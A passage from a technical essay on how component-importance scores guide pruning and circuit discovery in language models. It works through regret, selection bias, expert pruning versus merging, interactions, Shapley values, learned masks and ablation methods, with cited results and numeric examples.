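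A mediocre correlation can also be harmless. Suppose another score puts the right 50 components in the bottom half but reverses the order within each half. Rho is then only 0.50, yet an engineer who prunes exactly half of the components still makes the best possible choice, so her regret is zero. Regret measures only the loss caused by putting components on the wrong side of the pruning cutoff, while rho counts ranking errors everywhere, regardless of how much loss they cause.

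Random error in the scores causes a further problem, even if every score is right on average. Suppose 100 components each have a removal effect of 0.10, and their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 20 lowest scores will average about 0.03, because they belong to the components whose errors were most negative. These scores add up to a predicted loss increase of 0.6, but pruning the 20 components will raise the loss by 2.0.

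This is selection bias, and it remains when the components' real effects differ. If their removal effects also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the 20 lowest scores average about zero, while the real effects of those components average about 0.05. These components do matter less than most, but their scores make removing them appear to have almost no effect.

Soft uses have the same bias, but it does less damage. In the example with equal removal effects, the damage from pruning exceeds the prediction by 1.4, whereas the damage from a 10% perturbation exceeds it by only 0.014 under the quadratic model. Scoring the chosen components again on fresh text gives a fairer estimate, because the errors in the new scores did not influence the choice. The size of the errors depends on how much the scores vary between samples.

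### How much to remove

Whether a ranking error has any effect depends on the budget, meaning how many components are removed. With the four components and the faulty ranking A, D, B, C, an engineer who removes one component correctly picks A, and her regret is zero. Removing two gives a regret of 1.8. Removing three does 2.3 in damage instead of 0.6, a regret of 1.7. Removing all four gives zero regret because there is no choice to make. Misplacing D matters only when the cutoff falls between its position in the ranking and its correct position.

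Engineers often set the budget by hand. Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Model Pruning*, instead calculate how many components to keep from the scores themselves:

N_eff = (s_1 + … + s_N)² / (s_1² + … + s_N²)

Each s is the absolute value of a score, and the rule rounds N_eff down. If all scores are equal, N_eff is N and the engineer removes nothing. If one score is much larger than the rest, N_eff is close to 1.

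With the true removal effects as scores, N_eff is 2.6² / 4.14 = 1.6. The rule keeps only D, and removing the other three components raises the loss by 0.6. If D's score is wrongly 0.15, the ranking becomes A, D, B, C, but N_eff rises to 3.5. The rule then removes only A, so D is kept despite its low rank. If C's score is also wrongly 2.0, which is D's true effect, N_eff falls to 1.5. The rule then keeps only C, and the loss rises by 2.3.

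N_eff depends only on how the scores are distributed, so shuffling them at random among the components would leave it unchanged. The rule can therefore suggest where to cut off a good ranking, but it can't be used to check whether the ranking is good.

On GPT-2's 144 attention heads, a score based on activation times gradient gave an N_eff threshold of 141.4, and removing three heads raised perplexity from 34.86 to 35.20. A score based on the size of each head's output weights gave a threshold of 134.0, and removing ten heads raised perplexity to 37.14. The lower threshold thus led to more pruning and a larger rise in perplexity. Wang, Guralnik and colleagues derive an upper bound on the change in loss, but only for scores based on weight magnitude.

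They also tested the rule on individual weights in seven Llama and Llama 2 models, and averaged the results.

| Score and budget | Share of weights removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, fixed budget | 50% | 2.98 |
| Magnitude, budget from N_eff | 37% | 0.75 |
| Wanda, fixed budget | 50% | 0.80 |
| Wanda, budget from N_eff | 40% | 0.68 |

When half the weights are removed, scoring them with Wanda instead of magnitude avoids almost three-quarters of the rise in perplexity. This is evidence against the conclusion of Wang, Guralnik and colleagues that the main fault of magnitude pruning at 50% seems to be the rigid budget and not the score. Magnitude seems to be good enough for choosing roughly the first third of the weights to remove, and much less reliable beyond that.

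### Pruning experts or merging them

Mixture-of-experts models are a harder test of the idea that softer treatment is safer. In these models, many smaller networks, called experts, replace a single MLP block. A router picks a few experts for each token and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. Qwen3-30B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. All the experts have to stay in memory, so engineers often try to reduce their number.

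Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, compared several ways of choosing which experts to prune. The simplest score counts how often the router uses an expert. Expert activation norm (EAN) measures the size of an expert's outputs. Their own score, REAP, multiplies the size of each output by its router weight and averages the result over only the tokens that reach the expert, so a specialist does not score low merely because the model rarely needs it. These are the average results on code-writing tests:

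| Model (score when intact) | Experts removed | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (0.558) | 25% | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (0.636) | 25% | 0.516 | 0.623 | 0.624 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 (0.631) | 25% | 0.284 | 0.579 | 0.640 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

At 25% pruning, the choice of score made almost no difference on Qwen3-30B. At 50%, choosing by frequency destroyed Qwen3-Coder-480B's ability to write code, while choosing by REAP barely reduced it. An engineer who had compared the scores only on Qwen3-30B at 25% would have had no reason to expect this difference.

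Merging seems gentler than pruning because it averages the weights of low-scoring experts with those of others, so something of every expert survives. *PRIME* (2026) argues that pruning cannot preserve information from useful experts that the model rarely uses, because it either keeps or discards each expert. When Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, the merging method HC-SMoE scored 0.542 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.503 for the pruning method REAP. On code, however, HC-SMoE scored 0.364 and REAP scored 0.541.

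Their explanation is that the router loses control over the merged experts. Let f_i and f_j be the outputs of two experts, g_i and g_j their router weights, and r = g_i / (g_i + g_j) the share that goes to expert i. The share changes from token to token, but a merged expert has a fixed mixture, α·f_i + (1 − α)·f_j. If merging adds the two router weights together, the squared error is

(g_i + g_j)² · (r − α)² · ‖f_i − f_j‖²

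averaged over tokens. No fixed α can make this zero if r varies and the experts differ.

Suppose expert i always outputs 1, expert j always outputs −1, and the router sends 90% of tokens to i and 10% to j. The best merged expert outputs 0.8 for every token, so it is now off by 0.2 on the 90% of tokens that went to i. Its mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36. Pruning j doesn't change the output for those tokens and sends the others to the router's next choice. If that expert outputs −0.5, the mean squared error is 0.025. If it outputs 1, the error is 0.4, and merging is slightly better. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither method is best in every case, but they expect pruning to do better when a model has many experts and its router mixes them differently for each token.

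In those comparisons, the merging and pruning methods also differed in how they chose experts. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, largely removed this difference by comparing REAP with REAM, a merging method that uses REAP's score. Both methods keep almost the same experts, but REAP deletes the rest and REAM merges them into the ones it keeps. Rasymas and Kvedaras tested both methods on two models with about 30 billion parameters, using five tasks from a web-hosting company. Pruning was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons, and merging was significantly better in two.

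The gap between pruning and merging was widest when the models had to write text. With 25% of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its original score on writing tasks after pruning and 62.5% after merging. On tasks such as classification, it kept 101.5% after pruning and 97.7% after merging. Pruning half of the experts preserved more of the writing score than merging a quarter of them. Most of the loss on email templates came from answers that scored zero because they failed a basic requirement, such as valid formatting. These templates typically ran to thousands of tokens, so a model had many chances to make such a mistake.

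REAM does not add the router weights together, so the formula above does not directly explain its losses, but the way it forms groups may. At the 25% setting, it merges up to 15 experts into the highest-scoring one, then moves on to the next highest. Qwen3-30B has 32 experts to remove per layer at this setting, so the three highest-scoring experts absorb all of them. In the four-component example, suppose merging A and B into D halves the damage from fully perturbing A and B, to 0.15, but perturbs D by 40%. The total damage is 0.15 + 0.4² × 2.0 = 0.47, compared with 0.3 for discarding A and B, because merging also disturbs D, which is more important.

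The evidence against merging is mixed. Rasymas and Kvedaras compressed each model only once per setting, so their tests do not show how results vary between calibration samples, the text used to compute the scores. They also report that REAM's developers found it slightly better than REAP on generative tests of the same Qwen3 model at 25%, using the best of ten calibration mixtures. Other treatments may avoid the conflict. *DPMA* (2026) describes one called absorption, which discards an expert's weights but keeps its place in the router. When the router picks the missing expert, a learned share of that expert's router weight goes to one or more remaining experts, whose own weights need not change.

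### Retraining after removal

Lasby and colleagues did not retrain any of the compressed models they tested. Retraining can reduce the damage from a bad choice, as it did for Le Cun and colleagues, who could delete almost twice as many weights when they retrained. In mixture-of-experts models, it can also correct the router, which *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) describes as miscalibrated after pruning.

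Retraining can even change which component is best to remove. Suppose it recovers 95% of the loss from removing D but none of the loss from removing B. Removing D then leaves a loss of 0.1 and removing B leaves 0.2, so the ranking that seemed wrong would have led to the better decision. Removal effects measured before retraining are a poor guide when retraining can make up for the removal of some components much better than others.

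CircuitKIT includes a repair step that trains a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, on the pruned model. It adds these weights only to modules whose importance score exceeds a threshold. Seth and colleagues say this recovers a fraction of what pruning lost. The same scores can therefore determine both what the engineer removes and where the repair is applied. If a module survives pruning but its score is too low, it may get no adapter, even if an adapter there would have helped most.

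## Redundant and interacting components

The four-component example assumed that the effect of removing several components equals the sum of their individual removal effects. When it doesn't, an engineer can measure every individual effect exactly and still remove the wrong components.

Suppose heads A and B can each produce a behaviour worth 1.0 without the other, and head C contributes a separate 0.2. Removing A or B alone loses nothing, because the other still produces the behaviour, while removing C loses 0.2. An engineer who has to discard two heads based on these measurements therefore picks A and B, and loses 1.0. Discarding A and C would have lost only 0.2, so her regret is 0.8, even though all three measurements were correct.

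### The interaction term

An interaction is the part of a joint removal effect that the single removal effects do not account for. If Δ is the loss from removing a set of components, the interaction of A and B is

I(A, B) = Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B) = 1.0 − 0 − 0 = 1.0

For A and C, the interaction is 0.2 − 0 − 0.2 = 0, so they don't interact. Redundant components typically have a positive interaction, while components that work in series have a negative one. If D feeds E and the two together are worth 1.0, removing either or both loses 1.0, so I(D, E) = 1.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 = −1.0. Redundancy is the bigger danger in pruning, because redundant components get low scores and an engineer may remove all of them. Components in series get high scores, so an engineer usually keeps them.

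The sign of an interaction can depend on the unit of measurement. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into thousands of simple parts called subcomponents. In one test, the model had to close an angle bracket, and it gave the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The single drops add up to 0.693 and the joint drop is 0.501, so the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, is −0.19. If the effects are measured as increases in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, the single effects are 1.24 and 0.81 and the joint effect is 2.48, so the interaction is +0.42. The safest unit for computing interactions is therefore the one that will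 be used to judge the pruned model.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found redundancy when they studied the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small. Their circuit includes name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When they knocked out all the name movers together, other heads partly compensated for the loss. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, though only four behaved much like name movers.

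Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Removing a head changes the input to later heads, so self-repair doesn't require a mechanism for detecting damage. A backup head responds to this change, whereas head B in the example was doing the same work all along. In both cases, removing one head at a time makes an important function look dispensable.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already had a theory of what the name mover heads did and could remove them as a group. Methods that rank components one at a time would miss the backup heads because they don't remove components as a group.

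### Interactions inside a patching score

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that even the patching score of a single head includes an interaction, between that head and the rest of the model. Their argument compares the two directions of patching. Let Y(rest, head) be the model's performance when the rest of the model runs on one prompt and the head's activation comes from another. Then

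noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupt)

denoising effect = Y(corrupt, clean) − Y(corrupt, corrupt)

Noising measures what the model loses when one head is corrupted, and denoising measures what it regains when one head is restored. In the language of causal inference, these are the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the pure indirect effect (PIE). The difference between them is the interaction, INT, so

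NIE = PIE + INT

Noising head A has no effect because B still works. Denoising A restores the full 1.0 because A can produce the behaviour alone. INT is therefore −1.0, although the interaction between A and B was +1.0. The signs differ because INT compares A's contribution with and without a working B, and that contribution is smaller when B works. For two heads in series, noising gives 1.0, denoising gives 0, and INT is +1.0.

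Noising a component resembles removing it from an intact model, and denoising it resembles removing it when it is the only one left. Pruning a quarter of the heads falls between these two cases, so neither score matches it exactly.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive how large the interaction can be:

INT = δ_M · H · δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the head, and H is an average of the second derivatives of the model's performance. INT is zero if either change is zero or if the later layers respond linearly, so it should be small when the two prompts are very similar. The table shows how well the noising and denoising rankings of heads agreed in GPT-2 small.

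| Task and corrupt prompt | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a year that must be later than another | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The agreement was sometimes much worse in larger models. It fell to 0.15 on the names task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 on the years task in GPT-2 XL.

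A ranking can be incomplete even when agreement is high. With the names swapped, noising put none of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, in the top 26. One of them ranked second when the corrupt prompt used unrelated names. Using similar prompts reduces the interaction partly because it hides heads that do the same thing on both prompts.

Some benchmarks for circuit discovery contain hardly any interactions. They use small transformers compiled from known programs, so researchers can check a method against the right answer. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 for any component or input. A method can do well on those programs without being able to handle redundancy.

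In GPT-2 small, each direction of patching missed different heads. One name mover, head 9 in layer 9, had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.575. Its interaction of −2.281 left a noising effect of only 0.294, which ranked 12th. The four backup heads that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising missed heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position, because restoring one of them does almost nothing while the heads around it are still corrupted. All nine of these heads ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising.

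Larger groups can interact too, so the joint effect of removing a set of components is the sum of their single effects plus an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on. On 1,000 prompt pairs, patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads contributed 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but they pushed the model towards the wrong name once the circuit was corrupted, so patching them as well raised the logit difference by about 1.1.

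A head's own INT does not show which other heads it interacts with. Knocking out the name movers as a group hardly changed the effect of three of the four backup heads that resemble them (the interaction was at most 0.02 in size), even though all four had a negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers. A different backup head had an INT of only −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were knocked out. Another went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

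Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers who want a truly modular description of a component have to control for interactions when scoring it, but that the only methods guaranteed to do so need a full search over combinations. They recommend instead studying interactions as evidence about how the model works. For example, a large INT is a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt.

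When an engineer prunes a model, interactions among the removed components are part of the damage, so she has no reason to subtract them. She needs to estimate the damage from removing the whole set, and there are several ways to make that estimate more accurate.

### Rescoring and Shapley values

The most direct remedy is to remove one component, score the rest again, and repeat. In the example, A and B tie at zero, so the engineer removes either one, say A. After she rescores the rest, B's removal effect is 1.0 and C's is still 0.2. She then removes C, for a total loss of 0.2, the smallest possible.

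Removing k of n components this way takes n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1) measurements. Removing 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 4,554 measurements instead of 144. With a gradient score, each round takes only one backward pass over the data, but the scores are then approximations again. Removing components in batches also takes less computation, but A and B may then be removed in the same batch.

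Rescoring is a greedy method. It removes whichever component causes the smallest loss at each step, and it never restores one. Suppose two heads work in series, so that removing either or both causes a loss of 0.15, and removing a third head causes a separate loss of 0.1. If two heads are to be removed, rescoring removes the third head first and then one of the pair, for a total loss of 0.25. Removing the pair instead would cause a loss of only 0.15.

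Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid depending on one order of removal. A component's Shapley value is its removal effect averaged over every order in which someone could remove all the components:

φ_i = average over orders of [Δ(components before i, and i) − Δ(components before i)]

Removing A causes a loss of 1.0 if B has already been removed and no loss otherwise. B is removed before A in half of the orders, so A's value is 0.5. B's value is also 0.5, and C's is 0.2. The values add up to 1.2, the loss from removing all three. An engineer who discards the two components with the lowest values now correctly picks C and one of the redundant heads.

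But if she has to discard only one head, the Shapley values lead her to discard C, which has an effect of 0.2, when discarding A would have had no effect. Single removal effects lead her to the right choice here. No score that gives A and B the same value can be right for both one removal and two, unless she relies on breaking a tie, because C has to score higher than both of them when she removes one head and lower than both when she removes two. Greedy rescoring finds the correct order of removal, A, C, B, by treating the identical heads A and B differently.

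Shapley values also fail when there are many copies. If ten heads can each produce the behaviour alone, each has a value of 0.1, which is lower than C's 0.2. An engineer who removes the ten heads with the lowest values will delete every copy and lose 1.0. Removing C and nine of the copies would lose only 0.2.

Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for most models. They require the loss for every subset of components, and a model with 144 heads has 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43. Sampling random orders gives an estimate, but each order takes about 144 measurements, so 1,000 orders take about 144,000.

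### Adding pairwise terms

Another approach is to measure the interactions between pairs and add them to the single effects. Measuring all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, but the model's 32,491 connections form about 528 million pairs. Pairs are also not always enough. If three heads can each produce a behaviour alone, removing any one or two of them does not affect the behaviour. All the single effects and pairwise interactions are then zero, and the entire loss from removing all three comes from their three-way interaction.

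Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tested the value of pairwise measurements on an artificial network with redundant and essential units built in. Removing units one at a time was enough to identify the essential ones. Testing 56 pairs instead of 4 cut the average error in predicting untested interventions from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method found redundant pairs well but did not reliably find pairs that matter only in combination. Using these predictions to choose changes to the network worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than a simpler policy based directly on past measurements.

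Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, save computation by testing only components near the cutoff. They select features from a cross-layer transcoder, an extra network whose sparse features stand in for a model's MLP blocks and can write to several later layers. Their basic score, feature attribution patching (FAP), applies attribution patching to everything a feature writes to later layers. A variant called FAP-Synergy takes features close to the cutoff and tests each with eight features that are already safely above it. For a feature f and a partner c, it computes

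synergy = M(f, c) − M(f) − M(c)

where M is how much of the behaviour the features recover. It takes the median over the eight partners, puts it on a common scale, and adds three times the result to the feature's standardized FAP score if it is positive.

This formula measures synergy when components are restored, so its signs are the reverse of those for removal. Restoring A or B alone recovers 1.0, and restoring both also recovers 1.0, so their synergy is −1.0. FAP-Synergy sets negative values to zero, so it can rescue a feature that needs a partner, but it does nothing about redundant features that take up space in the budget. It rescued one feature that responds to words beginning with J. This feature had a synergy of +0.156 with a feature for given names and −0.375 with a feature for the name "Jacob". The "Jacob" feature probably carries much of the same information.

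Chen and colleagues kept only K features per prompt and tested how closely the output matched the original model's. The table shows KL divergence on the names task (lower is better).

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, K=50 | K=75 | K=200 | Gemma-2-2B, K=50 | K=75 | K=200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | – | 0.85 | 0.82 | – | 0.52 |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | – | 1.22 | 0.81 | – | 0.76 |

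With 50 features per prompt (K = 50), FAP-Synergy did about as well as FAP with 75, but its advantage had disappeared by K = 200. Chen and colleagues conclude that FAP-Synergy reduces the work of interpreting the features by 33%. That may not follow, because K is a count for each prompt, while the work depends on how many different features appear across all the prompts.

On Gemma at K = 50, patching one feature at a time did just as well without using interactions, so the improvement over FAP there is weak evidence that interactions matter. But single-feature patching hardly improved with a larger budget. Because of redundancy, patching a single feature often changed nothing. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma had any measurable effect, which left no basis for ranking the rest.

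### Learning all the gates together

A researcher can train the gates themselves instead of scoring components and then choosing among them. She keeps the loss function, adds a penalty for every open gate, and trains all the gates at once. Suppose the penalty in the example is 0.5 per open gate. Keeping all three heads gives a total of 1.5, all from penalties. Keeping only A gives 0.7, with 0.5 from the penalty and 0.2 from lost performance. Keeping none gives 1.2. The total is lowest when she keeps only A or only B, because closing the second of these gates loses 1.0 in performance and removes only 0.5 in penalties.

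In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used this method to prune translation models. The number of open gates has no useful gradient, so they made each gate random during training, with some probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and penalized the expected number of gates above zero. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost certain to be open or almost certain to be closed. They then fixed each gate at its more likely value.

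In an English–Russian model, Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. This is better than Michel and colleagues' pruning results, but the two aren't directly comparable because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights while they closed the gates. Some heads took on new functions as others were removed. The surviving heads were therefore the ones the retrained model needed, not necessarily the ones the original model had relied on most.

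Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, leave the model's weights alone and train gates that mix each head's output with noise:

new output = λ·h + (1 − λ)·ε

Here h is the head's normal output, and ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as that output. The gate λ lies between 0 and 1. The training objective is to add as much noise as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. The method needs no corrupt prompts, so it is easier to apply to new tasks. After training, Bian and colleagues choose a threshold that at most k gates exceed, keep the components with those gates as the circuit, and discard the rest.

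This final cut can bring back the original problem. Suppose the behaviour produced by A and B is worth λ_A + λ_B, up to a maximum of 1.0, and training ends with both gates at 0.5 and C's gate at 0.6. The soft mask retains 1.0 + 0.12 = 1.12 of the original 1.2. If the budget allows only one head, the threshold keeps C, and performance falls to 0.2, whereas keeping A would have given 1.0. The error arises because the cut ranks the gates one at a time after training has adjusted them together. Gates that end close to 0 or 1, as those of Voita and colleagues did, leave less room for this error. In either case, the engineer has to measure the model again after the cut, because the soft mask's performance is a poor guide to that of the pruned model.

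Training also takes many forward and backward passes, and the result depends on the size of the penalty. When components are redundant, the result may depend on the random starting point too, because keeping A is exactly as good as keeping B. Two selections that share few components can therefore be equally good for pruning.

### Masks that beat the full model

A model can do better on a task with a learned mask than without one. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example from their small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Given the text "The princess lost", the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586. They trained a mask to keep as few subcomponents as possible while still making "her" likely. The mask kept only six, and with all the others switched off, the probability rose to 0.895.

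The other subcomponents can still change the prediction when these six are fully on. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by keeping the six fully on and letting every other subcomponent take any setting from 0 to 1. With random settings, the probability of "her" was 0.969. They then used an optimizer to search for the most harmful settings, which is known as adversarial sampling. Four steps were enough to push the probability below 0.0005.

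They also trained a mask with adversarial sampling from the start, so it had to keep every subcomponent whose setting could spoil the prediction.

| Mask | Subcomponents kept | Rest switched off | Rest at random settings | Rest at adversarial settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without adversarial sampling | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Trained with adversarial sampling | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

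The six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female and that a verb like "lost" often precedes a pronoun. They are enough to produce "her". But in the full model, other subcomponents promote other words, and still others suppress those words. Switching off everything except the six removes both groups, so the mask never has to include the suppressing subcomponents.

A test that switches off all the components a mask leaves out can miss important ones if their effects cancel. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a wrong answer's logit and another subtracts 1.0. Removing both doesn't change the logit, so a mask can leave both out, but removing only the second makes the wrong answer more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count both as important.

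The adversarial test has weaknesses. An optimizer with enough steps can break almost any mask. The whole decomposition held up reasonably well against 20 steps but failed completely against 160, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not be desirable. Even the mask with 150 subcomponents fell short of the full model's 0.586 under adversarial settings, so it left out something relevant. The published examples also cover only a few prompts in one small model. Still, Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem to affect any search that uses masks without adversarial sampling, including much of the work on finding subnetworks.

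A mask that outperforms the full model is fine for pruning. The discarded parts will stay off, so the engineer doesn't need to know what would happen if someone turned half of them back on. But the mask has to work on all the inputs the pruned model will receive, and training it on one sentence about a princess gives no assurance of that.

An explanation, however, is a claim about the original model, with all its parts on. If the masked model gives "her" a probability of 0.895 and the full model gives it 0.586, the mask has turned off parts that affect the model's answer. A faithfulness score above 1 is therefore as much a warning as a score below 1.

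In the bracket example, the effect of removing subcomponents depended heavily on whether the rest of the model was intact. In the full model, removing the relevant subcomponents from the output of the second of its four attention layers cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In a model already reduced to the 158 subcomponents of the bracket mask, removing the same subcomponents left the probability at about 1.000. The second measurement is also correct, but it describes only the reduced model.

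## When the test removes components differently from the intervention

The effect of removing a component depends on what replaces it and on the state of the rest of the model. Patching replaces the component's activation with one from a contrasting prompt, mean ablation uses an average activation, and zero ablation uses zero. Each score correctly measures the effect of a different replacement, but an engineer who prunes a model needs only the score for the replacement that matches pruning.

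### One head, four replacements

Suppose a head outputs 5 on three-quarters of inputs and 9 on the rest. Suppose the loss rises by the absolute difference between the number later layers receive and the number they would normally receive.

| Replacement | Rise in loss | Closest intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a contrasting prompt | 0 or 4, depending on the pair | Steering |
| Average activation (6) | 1.5 on average | Pruning, with the average added back |
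| Zero | 6 on average | Pruning without repair |
| Least harmful constant (5) | 1 on average | Pruning, with a trained constant added back |

If the head outputs 5 on both prompts in a pair, patching shows no effect, although deleting the head would remove 5 from each. Patching replaces the activation a on one prompt with the activation a′ from the other. This is the same as adding a′ − a, so patching most resembles steering, which also adds a difference between activations.

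Mean ablation resembles pruning a head and then making a simple repair by adding its average output to the residual stream as a fixed vector. That average depends on the texts used to compute it. Wang and colleagues' average still indicated that a name was present, but an average over ordinary web pages probably would not.

### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose the replacement in the last row of the table. They fix a component's activation at the constant

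a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the activation fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives a*, so they start from the average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

Their argument separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the damage from false information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the input as a different one, or put later layers into a state that no training input produced. A constant carries no information about the input, so every constant deletes the same amount of information, and any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. A replacement drawn at random, independently of the input, can't have a lower expected loss than the best constant,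 because its expected loss is an average of the losses from the values it might take.

Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on the names task. They compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from patching, in which they replaced the names with random names.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with patching | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this ablation's damage (median) |
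|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Activation from a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, replacing it with the best constant did about a ninth of the damage that zeroing it did. On Li and Janson's account, the rest of the damage from zeroing is spoofing, so zero ablation greatly overstates how much information a component supplies, which is a good reason for a researcher to avoid it. But an engineer who prunes without repair has to count the spoofing, because the model she ships will suffer from it too. For her, the more worrying figure is the correlation of 0.590 between the effects of patching and zeroing a component. Even when both effects were measured exactly, on one task in a small model, patching was a mediocre guide to zeroing.

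The results also suggest that adding back a constant could repair much of the damage with little computation. But Li and Janson trained their constants on one task, and other kinds of text may need different ones. The figures in the table come from removing one component at a time, but the best constants still helped with larger removals. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, each chosen to suit its type of ablation, the loss was 32% lower with optimal ablation than with patching, 62% lower than with averages, and 88% lower than with activations from random prompts.

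### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the names task recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They had replaced whole heads with averages, at token positions the circuit specified. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the same circuit in other ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. When they replaced connections instead of heads, which matches the original hypothesis better, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they used activations from individual prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. Seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed had all used different combinations.

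The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67%. Calculating percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order produced substantially higher scores. The scores also varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

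Another of the retested circuits, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, helps to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When every activation in the model was replaced by an average, the model chose correctly about a third of the time, as if guessing. When the replacements came from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was never right, because those activations supplied a wrong answer, which is a clear case of spoofing. The circuit also scored zero with activations from the other prompt, but did far better with averages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats a circuit's performance with activations from another prompt as an upper bound on how well it would work alone. That goes too far if it is meant as a general rule.

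A mismatch can also make good search methods look bad. In one tiny transformer compiled from a known program, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but patching leaves it intact. Earlier researchers tested three search methods that relied on patching or approximations to it, but they counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, so all three methods seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to the one that patching requires and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three found it perfectly.

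They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation. For the names task, they recommend zero ablation if a researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that mechanism for granted. A pruned model also needs this mechanism, so the engineer pruning it can't take it for granted.

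In later results, the method of removal matters anywhere from a great deal to not at all. *Circuit Condensation* used patching to find circuits for completing Python documentation. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the method increases with the number of connections ablated. By contrast, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied attention heads that make a model add one to every sum when the examples in its prompt do so. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values tailored to each prompt made the model go back to giving the ordinary sum every time.

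When components are redundant, whether a test removes them one at a time or together can matter more than what replaces them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small to find the backup heads for the names task. It reports AUC, the probability that a ranking places a random backup head above a random other head. Ablating one head at a time gave an AUC of 0.603 when the head's output was replaced with zeros and 0.753 when it was replaced with an average. Scoring each head with other heads already ablated gave 0.941 to 0.974 across all four replacements tested.

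Some researchers now report how their results depend on the ablation instead of choosing just one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of heads under removal and under both directions of patching, without assuming that one circuit is right for all three.

### Patching and zero ablation in six model families

Seth and colleagues compared the two kinds of faithfulness when they validated CircuitKIT. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in six models for the names task and the years task. In the years task, the model must complete a year so that it is later than another year.

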